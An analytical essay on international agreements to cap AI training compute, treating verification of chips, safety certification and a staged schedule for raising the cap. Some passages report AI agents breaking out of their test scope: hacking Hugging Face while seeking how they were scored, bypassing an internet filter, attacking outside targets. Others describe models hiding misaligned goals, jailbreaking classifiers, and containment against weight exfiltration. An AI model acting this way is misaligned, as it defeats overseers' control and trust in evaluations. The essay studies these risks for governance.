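The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has written a full draft treaty. It fears that companies will soon build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, and that human extinction would probably follow. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap training until AI development stopped being catastrophically dangerous. The conditions for lifting the restrictions "may include":

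- a strong field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), with a record of solving problems over several years;
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution.

Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

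The four conditions appear in the paper's explanation but not in its treaty text. The treaty has unlimited duration, and although a party could withdraw on twelve months' notice, no article guarantees that the cap will ever rise. The Executive Council would have to agree to raise it. The council at first has only two members, the United States and China, and either could veto an increase whatever the evidence showed. The paper also sketches six stages. In the fifth, the world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and in the sixth it applies the solutions, but the sketch includes no test for moving from the fifth to the sixth.

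Other statements of the goal are just as broad. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), also from MIRI, would continue a halt until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. A public statement signed by tens of thousands of people in late 2025 asks for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. A certifier would need to know whose confidence or consensus counts and how to measure it.

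The track record is the most concrete of MIRI's conditions, but researchers would build it on models below the cap, and the certificate would have to cover larger ones. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability. Their draft lets a technical body authorise runs above the cap for purposes such as safety evaluation, which would allow a few controlled tests on larger models. But each test would require training the kind of model the halt is meant to prevent.

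#### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario known as Plan A, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its creators call it a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (9 July 2026) reports their view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

In the Plan A scenario, AI training continues under a rising ceiling on capabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains that the United States and China would raise the ceiling at the same time and at the same rate. Neither country could therefore gain a lead by qualifying first. In the mid-2030s both would pause once AI systems were about as able as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment.

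The scenario then has two further steps. Once people are very certain that the expert-level systems are aligned, perhaps around 2040, governments give them the final say over a few of the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. The second step, building superintelligence, requires stronger proof, and by then the AI systems would be advising on whether it exists. Alexander writes that if they say it will take until 2100, people should give them until 2100. If people had wrongly trusted the systems at the first step, they would be relying on those same systems for advice at the second.

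Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who present an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, report that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Plan A is therefore formally conditional, but its designers also feel pressure not to wait too long. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons not to wait fifty years. Agreements collapse, and the post cites the Iran deal, which "barely made it two years". A secret project with a small share of the world's chips might catch up after a decade or more. Better chips and algorithms might eventually let someone train a dangerous model on too little hardware to detect.

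The two groups also accept different amounts of risk. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, and defends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Even a certifier with perfect information would need to know which standard to apply, and if the agreement required only that training be "safe," the certifier would have to choose the standard itself.

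Plan A also has no equivalent of the IAEA. According to Rodriguez and Cox, each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what they were doing. Washington and Beijing would see the same evidence, but they would have to agree on what it meant each time they raised the ceiling.

### Finke's four tests

Finke proposes four tests for a relaxation condition:

- Accuracy: the condition is met only when the parties have adequately dealt with the risks, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it.
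- Verifiability: everyone can tell whether it has been met, from evidence that all the signatories trust.
- Preservation of sovereignty: governments keep a plausible way out if their own assessment changes.
- Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

Finke puts accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking depends on governments fearing AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would care more about the other three. In 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing was behaving as if it were that afraid.

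The table gives Finke's grades for seven kinds of condition, with the tests in that order. "Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI, and "later specification" means agreeing now to write the conditions later.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
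| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Later specification | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

No condition scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. Iran's first milestone probably would have, though that is an inference, not a grade Finke gave. Centrifuges and enriched uranium were close to the danger itself, so counting them measured the risk the E3/EU+3 most wanted to reduce. Counting chips and training runs measures the danger less directly, because the harm depends on what the resulting model can do and whether people can control it.

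The grades are one researcher's qualitative judgements, and some look generous. Finke gives the absence of incidents a medium grade for accuracy, but writes that a quiet period under the cap may be weak evidence about development above it. One database lists 370 incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 (57%) to malicious actors, so a fall in the total might reflect better policing. A global project gets a high grade for verifiability because outsiders can see whether it exists, but its members would still have to decide when further development was safe.

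Someone would have to judge progress in preparedness, the only condition with a high grade for accuracy. Finke considers a council of experts that would estimate the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years, with and without the agreement. The sensible rule would be to end the agreement once it no longer lowered that chance by much, though Finke's text states the comparison the other way round, apparently by mistake. Unlike with a fixed safety standard, a government could threaten to leave, which would make waiting look more dangerous and bring the relaxation forward without making any model safer.

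The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. This would be easier to verify, since experts can check a proof. The certification would be accurate only if solving those problems made the next model safe, and the drafters would have to settle that when they wrote the list.

### What inspectors could count

Facts about compliance include how many chips a country has declared, which data centres inspectors have visited, and how large each training run was. The UN scientific advisers' brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify. Governments can control where the hardware goes, or change its design so that it reports its own use.

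#### Finding the chips

The MIRI draft would require owners to declare any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Authorities would compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies, and would also use power consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers. They would move smaller clusters into monitored sites. The IAEA's work on Iran's uranium ore and rotor tubes similarly starts from the supply and looks for what has gone missing.

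According to Astral Codex Ten, the Plan A team estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, though nobody has attempted such a search. *Additional research for Plan A*, an online discussion, quotes a related estimate from the team that a well-run Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently.

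A small percentage can still be a large number of chips. One participant in the discussion puts the team's median estimate at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and another notes that this does not account for detection. The run of 10^26 FLOP that would take 100,000 H100s about 29 days would take 1.5 million about two days if their owner could link them together, though that would be hard to do in secret. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A certificate should therefore state an upper limit on missing chips as a number, not a percentage.

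Plan A estimates that the hidden share would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on how fast a secret project could improve its algorithms. Because the plan makes research public, such a project could use everything the monitored companies published.

#### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors would also have to tell the training of new models from the running of existing ones. Scher and colleagues list several methods:

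- inspectors and tamper-proof cameras on site;
- measurements of power, heat and network traffic;
- monitoring features built into the chips;
- declarations of what the chips have computed;
- repeating some of the declared work to see whether the results match.

With the algorithms of 2025, training a model needed much faster connections between chips than running one did. Inspectors could therefore fit a cluster with slow cables, so that it could still serve customers but could barely train models. Similarly, the welded pipework on Iran's test centrifuges let the machines spin without yielding enriched uranium.

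Verification technology is immature. Scher and colleagues write that present systems for remote monitoring probably have security flaws that chip owners could exploit, so inspectors would need to be on site or the chips would have to be switched off. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an Oxford paper, finds that no single technique protects chips well enough against tampering during manufacturing, and recommends several layers of checks. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects technical and political barriers to make some activities hard to verify, above all the use of AI in mobile devices such as weapons. A cap on training is easier to verify because large training runs take place in large buildings.

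In July 2026 Scott Alexander estimated on Astral Codex Ten that the necessary monitoring technology was one to two years away. He has recommended grants to organisations developing it, so he knows the work but also has a stake in it. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. By comparison, the IAEA already operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place worldwide, according to the MIRI paper.

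#### What a count could release

An AI agreement could make some relief depend only on facts that inspectors can verify, as the Iran deal did. The MIRI draft comes close to this. Members could keep using their chips for existing AI services as long as inspectors could verify that use, and would have to switch off the rest. Better monitoring built into the chips would then allow wider use with fewer visits. Inspectors could reverse a mistake by turning the chips off again.

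Counting would not justify a higher cap, because it would show that the halt was working but provide no information about the next model. The count would also become less informative about the halt itself over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a run of the same size would produce a model that would have needed 243 times as much computation at the start (3^5). Inspectors could truthfully certify that every run was below the cap while the models became far more capable.

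For this reason the MIRI draft also restricts research on algorithms and limits larger monitored runs to approved techniques. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which would make the task feasible, but a certifier could be less confident about what those people were thinking than about how many chips a building held.

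### What a safety finding would have to establish

Anyone certifying a higher cap would have to judge a model that does not exist yet. Scher and colleagues write that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI system will be able to do before it is trained. The certifier could examine the best models trained under the old cap, the developer's methods and the security of its data centre, and would have to infer from these whether a larger model would be safe.

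*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes formal checkpoints at which an AI project would have to present an affirmative safety case, a structured argument that the next stage is safe, before going ahead. A board of technical experts with authority from Congress could approve or refuse the training of a new model. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a condition for relaxing limits should. But the proposal concerns a single national project, and China would have no reason to accept the findings of a board that answered to Congress.

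#### Resistance to misuse

Finke describes a test that could serve as a milestone. Testers with a financial incentive spent about 3,000 hours in total trying to get past constitutional classifiers, which are filters meant to stop people from getting dangerous information out of a model. None found a method that produced harmful answers to all ten test questions, though many succeeded on some. In an open online challenge that followed, several people found methods that worked on all ten within five days.

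If an agreement had required that no tester defeat the system on every question, the closed test with hired experts would have raised the cap, but the one-week public challenge would have kept it in place. Such a milestone therefore has to specify who may attack the system, for how long and for what reward. The public challenge is closer to the conditions a model meets once the public can use it.

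Testing also has a statistical limit. If a system passes every one of *n* independent tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about

3 ÷ *n*

at the usual 95% level of confidence. Three hundred clean tests are thus compatible with a failure rate of 1%, and a system that handled a million requests a day would then fail about 10,000 times. To show a rate below one in a million, the certifier would need about three million clean tests. The formula assumes that the tests resemble real use, and attackers look for the cases that the tests left out.

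#### What evaluations in 2026 could show

Evaluations in 2026 were good at finding bad behaviour. In September the UK's AI Security Institute reported tests of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most advanced released model, in a simulated network with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A certifier could use a result like that to refuse to relax training limits, but a result of zero would have been much weaker evidence for relaxing them.

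Tests of AI capability were becoming too easy to measure the strongest models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimates the longest task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In May 2026 it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level. An agreement that tied the cap to such a measure would need harder tests before anyone could certify the results.

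#### Alignment

Alignment is harder to certify than resistance to misuse, mainly because a system might pretend to be aligned. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox present, Kokotajlo says that a capable system with the wrong goals might understand its situation and hide those goals until it no longer had to. The system would then behave well in every test, so more tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

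Inspectors in Iran faced a milder version of this problem. Iran's good conduct from 2016 to 2018 was compatible with a plan to wait until the limits expired. But Iran could not build a bomb without uranium, and the uranium was under seal, so the inspectors did not need to know its intentions. The equivalent in AI would be a way to look inside the model. One line of research tries to identify every distinct concept a model uses in its computation and to explain its outputs in terms of those concepts. Finke notes that researchers have not agreed on a precise version of this goal that could serve as a condition for resuming training. Another approach would be to prove mathematically that a system meets safety requirements, but Finke adds that many developers treat this as unachievable.

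#### Containment

Plan A's safety argument for the expert-level systems relies on control, which means keeping them in data centres they could not escape even if they tried, so it does not require them to be aligned. Astral Codex Ten describes searches of people entering and leaving, human monitors, AI systems from rival companies and countries that watch one another, and network links so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades.

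Parts of this argument could be quantified. The time needed to copy a model out is the size of its weights divided by the speed of the link. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits. For copying it to take at least 20 years, or about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, the link could carry no more than about 25,000 bits a second, which is slower than a late-1990s dial-up modem. Inspectors could install and seal such a link.

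At that speed the data centre could send out only about 500 words of ordinary text a second, which is enough for research reports but far too little for a service with millions of customers. A site that served the public would need a faster link, so its safety case would have to rely more on monitoring the data sent over it. Drafters could therefore allow sealed research sites a higher cap than commercial ones, although none of these proposals does so.

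Containment is the safety finding closest to the Iran milestone, because inspectors could physically check much of it. But Alexander writes that containment measures would not hold a true superintelligence, so a certificate based on them could support training only up to roughly human level.

### The laboratories' own pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped and restarted some of their training in 2026, which gives a small record of how companies decide to resume when no treaty applies.

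In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened security controls, according to Reuters. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) meant for deployed versions of its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI thus wrote the controls that served as the stated standard and decided when its work met them. The research groups METR and Redwood published reports on the attack two days before the largest run restarted, but they were investigating what had happened in July, not whether the next run would be safe.

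On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outsiders and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic, too, decided for itself when to resume.

In late September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only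 when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Press coverage up to early October reported no restart.

That condition doesn't specify a safeguard, a test or an outside judge. OpenAI could say it had met the condition after a week or a year, and nobody else could show that it was wrong. The company did have an incentive to be careful, since another escape would have harmed it. Reuters reported that it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. Evidently a company can act on an unfavourable finding about its own product, but under a treaty a rival government would also have to believe the company's favourable findings.

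In September Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators from independent organisations inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September that provides for external auditors. Evaluators who had watched several pauses and restarts from the inside would be obvious recruits for an international certifier, but neither company's promise gives them the power to prevent a restart.

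### Acting on the evidence

One objection to all such schemes is that good evidence does not ensure that governments will act on it. The IAEA reported that Iran was complying, and the United States left the deal anyway. The agency later reported Iran's breaches for six years before the E3 triggered snapback. More accurate reports would not have changed either outcome, because governments already had the information and acted for other reasons.

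The objection applies less to raising a cap than to punishing a breach. If the cap stays in place until the certifier reports a favourable finding, governments do not have to do anything after an unfavourable one. Enforcement becomes the problem if a government trains above the cap without a certificate.

Plan A tries to keep either side from gaining by breaking the deal. Each side would place its newest data centres where the other could reach and disable them. Kokotajlo says in the same interview that if the deal broke down, the data centres built since it began should be destroyed, so that nobody could restart the race with far more computing power than before. Such threats can deter a government that knows it is cheating, but they are less effective against officials who persuade themselves that a warning is a false alarm.

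Someone has to judge whether a gap in the chip records is a clerical error or a sign of a hidden data centre, and whether a safety case is sound. Plan A's list of possible failures includes regulators who defer to the companies they oversee and decision-makers who approve safety cases because they want to succeed. The Iran deal used measurements to limit this kind of discretion but could not remove it, as the confidential rulings on which uranium to count showed.

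The MIRI draft has a partial remedy for individual runs. Any run large enough to need monitoring would require written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. An inspector has little reason to explain away a warning about a rival country's model. The arrangement would fail if both governments were impatient to resume, and either could refuse without good grounds. The technical body could also pause a run that showed worrying capabilities. If a party discovered a run above the cap, that run could resume only with the body's approval.

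### Gaming a milestone

Any condition that releases something valuable gives people a reason to satisfy its wording. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet a relaxation condition, whatever its purpose, and others to work equally hard to keep it from being met. Someone who wanted the cap to stay could deliberately cause AI-related incidents. If the condition required a particular country to join a global project, that country could hold up the relaxation by staying out.

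AI systems may also game a test themselves. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation was scored. That evaluation would not have raised a cap, but a system that looks for the scoring rule instead of doing the task would produce misleading evidence on a test that could.

The certifier can use some defences familiar from examinations, such as keeping the questions secret, changing them each time, running the tests on its own equipment and publishing the pass mark in advance. Secrecy is a problem between rivals, because a government cannot check a test it has not seen. The United States and China could each write half of the questions and keep them sealed until the day of the test. Either government might then write questions that no system could pass, to block the other side. But this would also block its own side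 if the cap rose for both countries together, and only after the leading models of both had passed the whole test.

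## A worked schedule for lifting a cap on training compute in stages

Finke pictures a training halt ending through gradual increases in the cap, each with its own condition, but does not say how large the increases should be or how far apart. Choosing specific numbers reveals conflicts that are hard to see in a general description. The schedule in this section is an illustration, not a published proposal, and it starts from the limits in MIRI's draft treaty.

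The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from inspectors, who could also monitor them. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored site. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore cross the lower threshold without approval, but breaking the ban would take much longer.

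A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of finished models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall the released weights, but the limit would stop people from improving those models much. The example keeps this limit for old models throughout.

The example then raises the cap tenfold three times.

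| Training compute (FLOP) | Place in the example | Known models nearby | Time for one run at a one-gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Starting cap | DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24), DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10^24) lie just above | 1 hour |
| 10^25 | Step 1 | All three would be legal | 10 hours |
| 10^26 | Step 2 | | 4 days |
| 10^27 | Step 3 | | 6 weeks |

The times are based on half of the site's power reaching H100s that draw 700 watts each, and on the chips achieving 40% of full speed, as in the earlier run-time calculation. Newer chips do more work per watt, so real runs would be shorter.

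Scher and colleagues set the ban slightly below the models near the frontier in August 2025, as a buffer against better algorithms. They point out that the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty also set limits below what its parties already had, and required them to scrap dozens of warships.

The largest runs of 2026 are harder to place on the schedule because developers publish few figures. Finke discusses frontier training in terms of gigawatt-scale data centres. Such a site could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about six weeks, so the largest current runs probably fall around the second and third steps. If so, developers would need at least three years under the example schedule to return to roughly their current scale.

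### The example schedule

Each step requires a compliance certificate from inspectors and a safety finding from a panel of nine experts. The United States names three of the experts, China names three, and the other parties together name three. A dagger marks each number chosen for the example, and the rest come from the draft treaty.

| | Step 1: 10^25 FLOP† | Step 2: 10^26 FLOP† | Step 3: 10^27 FLOP† |
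|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance certificate | Inspectors have registered every cluster above 100 H100s | Inspectors have registered every cluster above 16 H100s, and no more than 10,000† are missing | The same, after a fresh count |
| Safety finding | Models trained near the old cap passed the agreed misuse tests, and their data centres passed containment tests | The same, and the panel's forecasts for step 1 models came true | The same, and the models pursue the goals their developers intended |
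| Minimum holding period | 12 months† from the start | 12 months† from step 1 | 12 months† from step 2 |
| Panel silent after 60 days† | Cap stays; panel must explain in writing | Cap stays; panel must explain in writing | Cap stays; panel must explain in writing |
| Panel split | Step opens with 6† of 9 votes | Step opens with 7† of 9 votes | Step opens with 8† of 9 votes |
| Withdrawn on a breach | The offender's licences above 10^24 FLOP | The offender's licences above 10^25 FLOP† | The offender's licences above 10^26 FLOP† |

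The registration milestones follow an appendix to the draft treaty. Under the appendix, authorities are expected to have found all clusters above 100 H100s by day 100 but have two years to find those between 16 and 100. The treaty's Article V gives governments only 120 days to register everything, which seems optimistic given the appendix's timeline.

The allowance for missing chips would be hard to meet. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. To get the number missing below 10,000, inspectors would have to find at least 90% of those chips, and perhaps 99%.

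The second column contains forecasts because nobody can test a model before it exists. Before step 1 opened, the panel would record what it expected models trained with 10^25 FLOP to be able to do. If those models turned out much more capable than forecast, the panel would have poor grounds for vouching for the next tenfold increase.

### What the schedule takes from the Iran deal

The compliance certificate is modelled on Implementation Day. Inspectors report on things they can count, and governments do not vote on the report. The parties would also draft licences for larger runs during the holding period, just as the EU and the United States prepared their sanctions relief before January 2016.

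The rule on silence copies snapback, under which the UN sanctions returned if the Security Council did nothing. It does the opposite of Transition Day, which would have brought more relief in 2023 even without a finding from the IAEA. No stage in the example opens by default, because nobody can untrain a model.

The safety finding has no close counterpart in the Iran deal. The Broader Conclusion also required judgement, but it could only bring forward relief that was already scheduled. The holding period is new as well, since Iran's first relief came on the day of the inspectors' report. It gives people time to find flaws in the models trained at one step before anyone trains larger ones.

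Under the Iran deal, five of the Joint Commission's eight members could settle an access dispute, whatever the stakes. The example requires more votes at each successive step because a mistake at a later step would release more compute. If a step needs six votes, neither Washington's three experts nor Beijing's three could block it alone. If it needs seven, either group could, and if it needs eight, any two experts could.

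Under the Iran deal, snapback restored all the earlier UN sanctions at once after a breach, which made governments slow to use it. In this example schedule, a breach reverses only one step of relief, and only for the party responsible.

### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

A fixed cap allows more capable models as training methods improve. It gains the equivalent of a tenfold step after

Months = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly gain in efficiency)

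At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, that is about 25 months, but the rate is uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier frontier models with less compute and found yearly savings from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. It calls this method unreliable because there were few models to compare.

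| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Months to gain a tenfold step | What a run of 10^27 FLOP in month 36 is worth with the methods of month 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Estimate cited by Scher and colleagues | 25 | 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 6 times | Illustrative | 15 | 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| 10 times | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 12 | 10^30 FLOP |
| 60 times | Highest estimate in *The Closing Window* | 7 | 2.2 × 10^32 FLOP |

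Even at the slowest of these rates, better methods triple what developers can do with the same compute each year. Over the three years in which the example raises the cap a thousandfold, effective compute would therefore rise 27,000-fold. Better methods also weaken the rule on silence. If the panel made no decision for two years, the cap would stay at the same number, but developers could use nine times as much effective compute, an increase of almost a full step that nobody had certified.

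#### Why progress might slow during a halt

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured algorithmic progress may come from larger computing budgets, because some methods help only in large runs. It extrapolates that two such changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to transformers (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Compute budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year. If a cap stopped that growth, there would be fewer such gains.

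Others doubt that a cap would slow research much. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute developers had needed to create 36 methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024. Half of the methods would have been possible even under a cap of eight H100s per developer. But among the methods that needed substantial resources, the compute required doubled each year, so a cap might hold back more of the later ones.

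The two findings are compatible because Barnett counted methods without weighing how much each contributed, and one method can matter more than dozens of others. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. If the 36 methods had contributed equally and a cap had prevented half of them, the yearly gain would fall from 3 times to about 1.7 times, and gaining a tenfold step under a fixed cap would take 50 months. This is a rough illustration, since nobody has observed research under a binding international cap.

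The draft treaty's restrictions on algorithm research would slow progress further. But Scher and colleagues warn that a model able to automate much of AI development might find better algorithms fast enough to make up for limits on hardware.

#### A cap that tightens

The parties could keep the cap equally strict in practice by lowering it each year at the rate at which training methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. Each step would then raise the cap tenfold from its level at the time. After three steps and three years, it would be about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a small fraction of what a gigawatt site can do in six weeks. Developers would object that they had passed every test and still could not train at the scale they had used before the halt.

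Unmonitored clusters limit how far this approach can go. *The Closing Window* notes that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, people could train one on a small cluster that nobody watches. If that compute falls threefold each year, then after 25 months 16 H100s could do in 73 days what had taken them two years. Keeping the original margin would mean cutting the limit on unmonitored chips to about two H100s after two years. The draft treaty's appendix gives "Never" as the date by which authorities could register single chips.

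Someone would also have to measure the progress. The certifier could train a small reference model each year, using the best approved methods and a fixed 10^22 FLOP, and compare it with the previous year's model. But developers might hide their best methods, and small runs would miss gains that appear only at large scale.

The draft treaty lets its Director-General lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either the United States or China can block approval, so either could restore the higher cap on its own. In the example, the yearly reduction should instead take effect automatically unless the parties vote to stop it.

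### Holding periods and the time to respond

A year between steps gives testers time to study the models from the previous step and gives both countries time for safety research. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A mutual 12-month pause with safety research lowers it to 27%, a 24-month pause to 7%, and a 36-month pause to 2.3%. A fourth year lowers it only to 1.5%.

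These figures assume that the danger ends for everyone once the first country reaches the most advanced stage, for example because it can then defend the others. If each country's risk instead lasted until it completed its own programme, a 24-month pause would still leave a 79% chance of catastrophe. In that case, a long holding period would achieve little unless both countries used safe methods when they resumed. Gan calls the calibration behind these percentages illustrative, so the difference between the two cases matters more than either set of numbers.

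Long holding periods also give a follower that cheats more time to catch up. Cheating becomes much less attractive if the leader is due to resume before the follower can catch up. In Gan's main example, catching up takes 12 months if the follower starts cheating at the beginning of a pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two. The first holding period, at 12 months, is just short enough, but the next two are too long. A follower that started cheating in month 12 would overtake the leader in month 21, three months before step 2 could open. One that started in month 24 would overtake the leader six months before step 3 could open.

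The schedule would pass Gan's test throughout only if the second and third holding periods shrank to about eight and six months. But larger models probably need longer safety study. The parties could avoid this conflict by limiting the total number of chips, since the window shortens as that number grows. The draft treaty already allows its Executive Council to limit yearly production of AI chips. The example therefore needs an agreed ceiling on chips from the first day. Gan's figures are only a rough guide after step 1, because they assume that neither country's best model improves during the pause.

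A single illegal run leaves far less time to respond than any holding period does. Under the draft treaty, a government accused of a violation has five days to explain itself, but a one-gigawatt site could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in four days. Inspectors therefore have to approve a run before it begins. Later steps are easier to police because a run that exceeds the cap by one step takes weeks by the end of step 2, compared with hours at the start of the example.

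### A disputed inspection after the first step

Suppose that in month 15, three months after step 1, American intelligence suspects that a Chinese aluminium smelter hides 10,000 undeclared H100s. The draft treaty singles out smelters for inspection because their power use could conceal a data centre. It also estimates that intelligence services could probably find sites of about this size.

Under the draft, China must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain within five days. If Washington is not satisfied, it can request a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council approves, China has 24 hours to admit inspectors. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. This is much faster than the Iran deal's 24-day procedure, but China's veto on the Council would let it block an inspection on its own territory, which Iran could not do.

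In the example, a veto would delay step 2 because inspectors could not finish counting the missing chips, but the delay would come too late to deny China much. Ten thousand H100s could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days and one of 10^26 in 289. By month 24, when step 2 would normally open, the hidden site at the smelter could have trained nine unmonitored models at the legal size or almost completed one at the next size up.

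To fix this, the suspected country should have no vote on its own inspection, and a refusal of access lasting more than seven days should count as a breach. China's licences above 10^24 FLOP would then lapse before the hidden chips at the smelter had finished a quarter of one large run. Seven days is illustrative, but the limit must be much shorter than the 29 days those chips need to complete the run.

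The United States might make false accusations to interrupt Chinese training, or to get inspectors into a military site. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year on each country's territory and requires both governments to approve the inspectors. The parties could further discourage false accusations by suspending both countries' largest runs while a refusal lasted, so the accuser would gain no lead from the dispute. China could then interrupt American training by refusing access, but its own largest runs would be suspended too.

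### A party leaves after the second step

Suppose the United States announces in month 30 that it will leave the treaty. The cap has stood at 10^26 FLOP for six months. The draft treaty requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment before it leaves. A government leaving to train larger models would be very unlikely to agree to that. The draft's last resort is force, including sabotage and air strikes on data centres, which would be alarming between nuclear powers.

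With Finke's four months' notice instead, the cap and inspections would last until month 34. If both countries were free of them from that day, American developers could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP at a one-gigawatt site about six weeks later, which is when step 3 could have opened anyway. Withdrawing would therefore save almost no time if Washington expected the panel to approve step 3. Its main benefit would be avoiding the safety finding, so drafters should expect governments to threaten withdrawal after a refusal or when they foresee one.

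Neither country could take back models the other had already trained. The parties could require developers to keep the weights of new models in sealed storage for the holding period, but a government that left the agreement could break the seals on its own soil. Inspectors would learn of this but could not stop it.

Scher and colleagues describe stronger barriers to leaving the agreement, including hardware locks that several countries must keep renewing and switches that let either government permanently shut off the other's chips. They cite an estimate that developing on-chip controls able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years. Step 2 could open after two years, possibly before the locks exist. Making working locks a condition of step 2 would be safer but might delay it for years.

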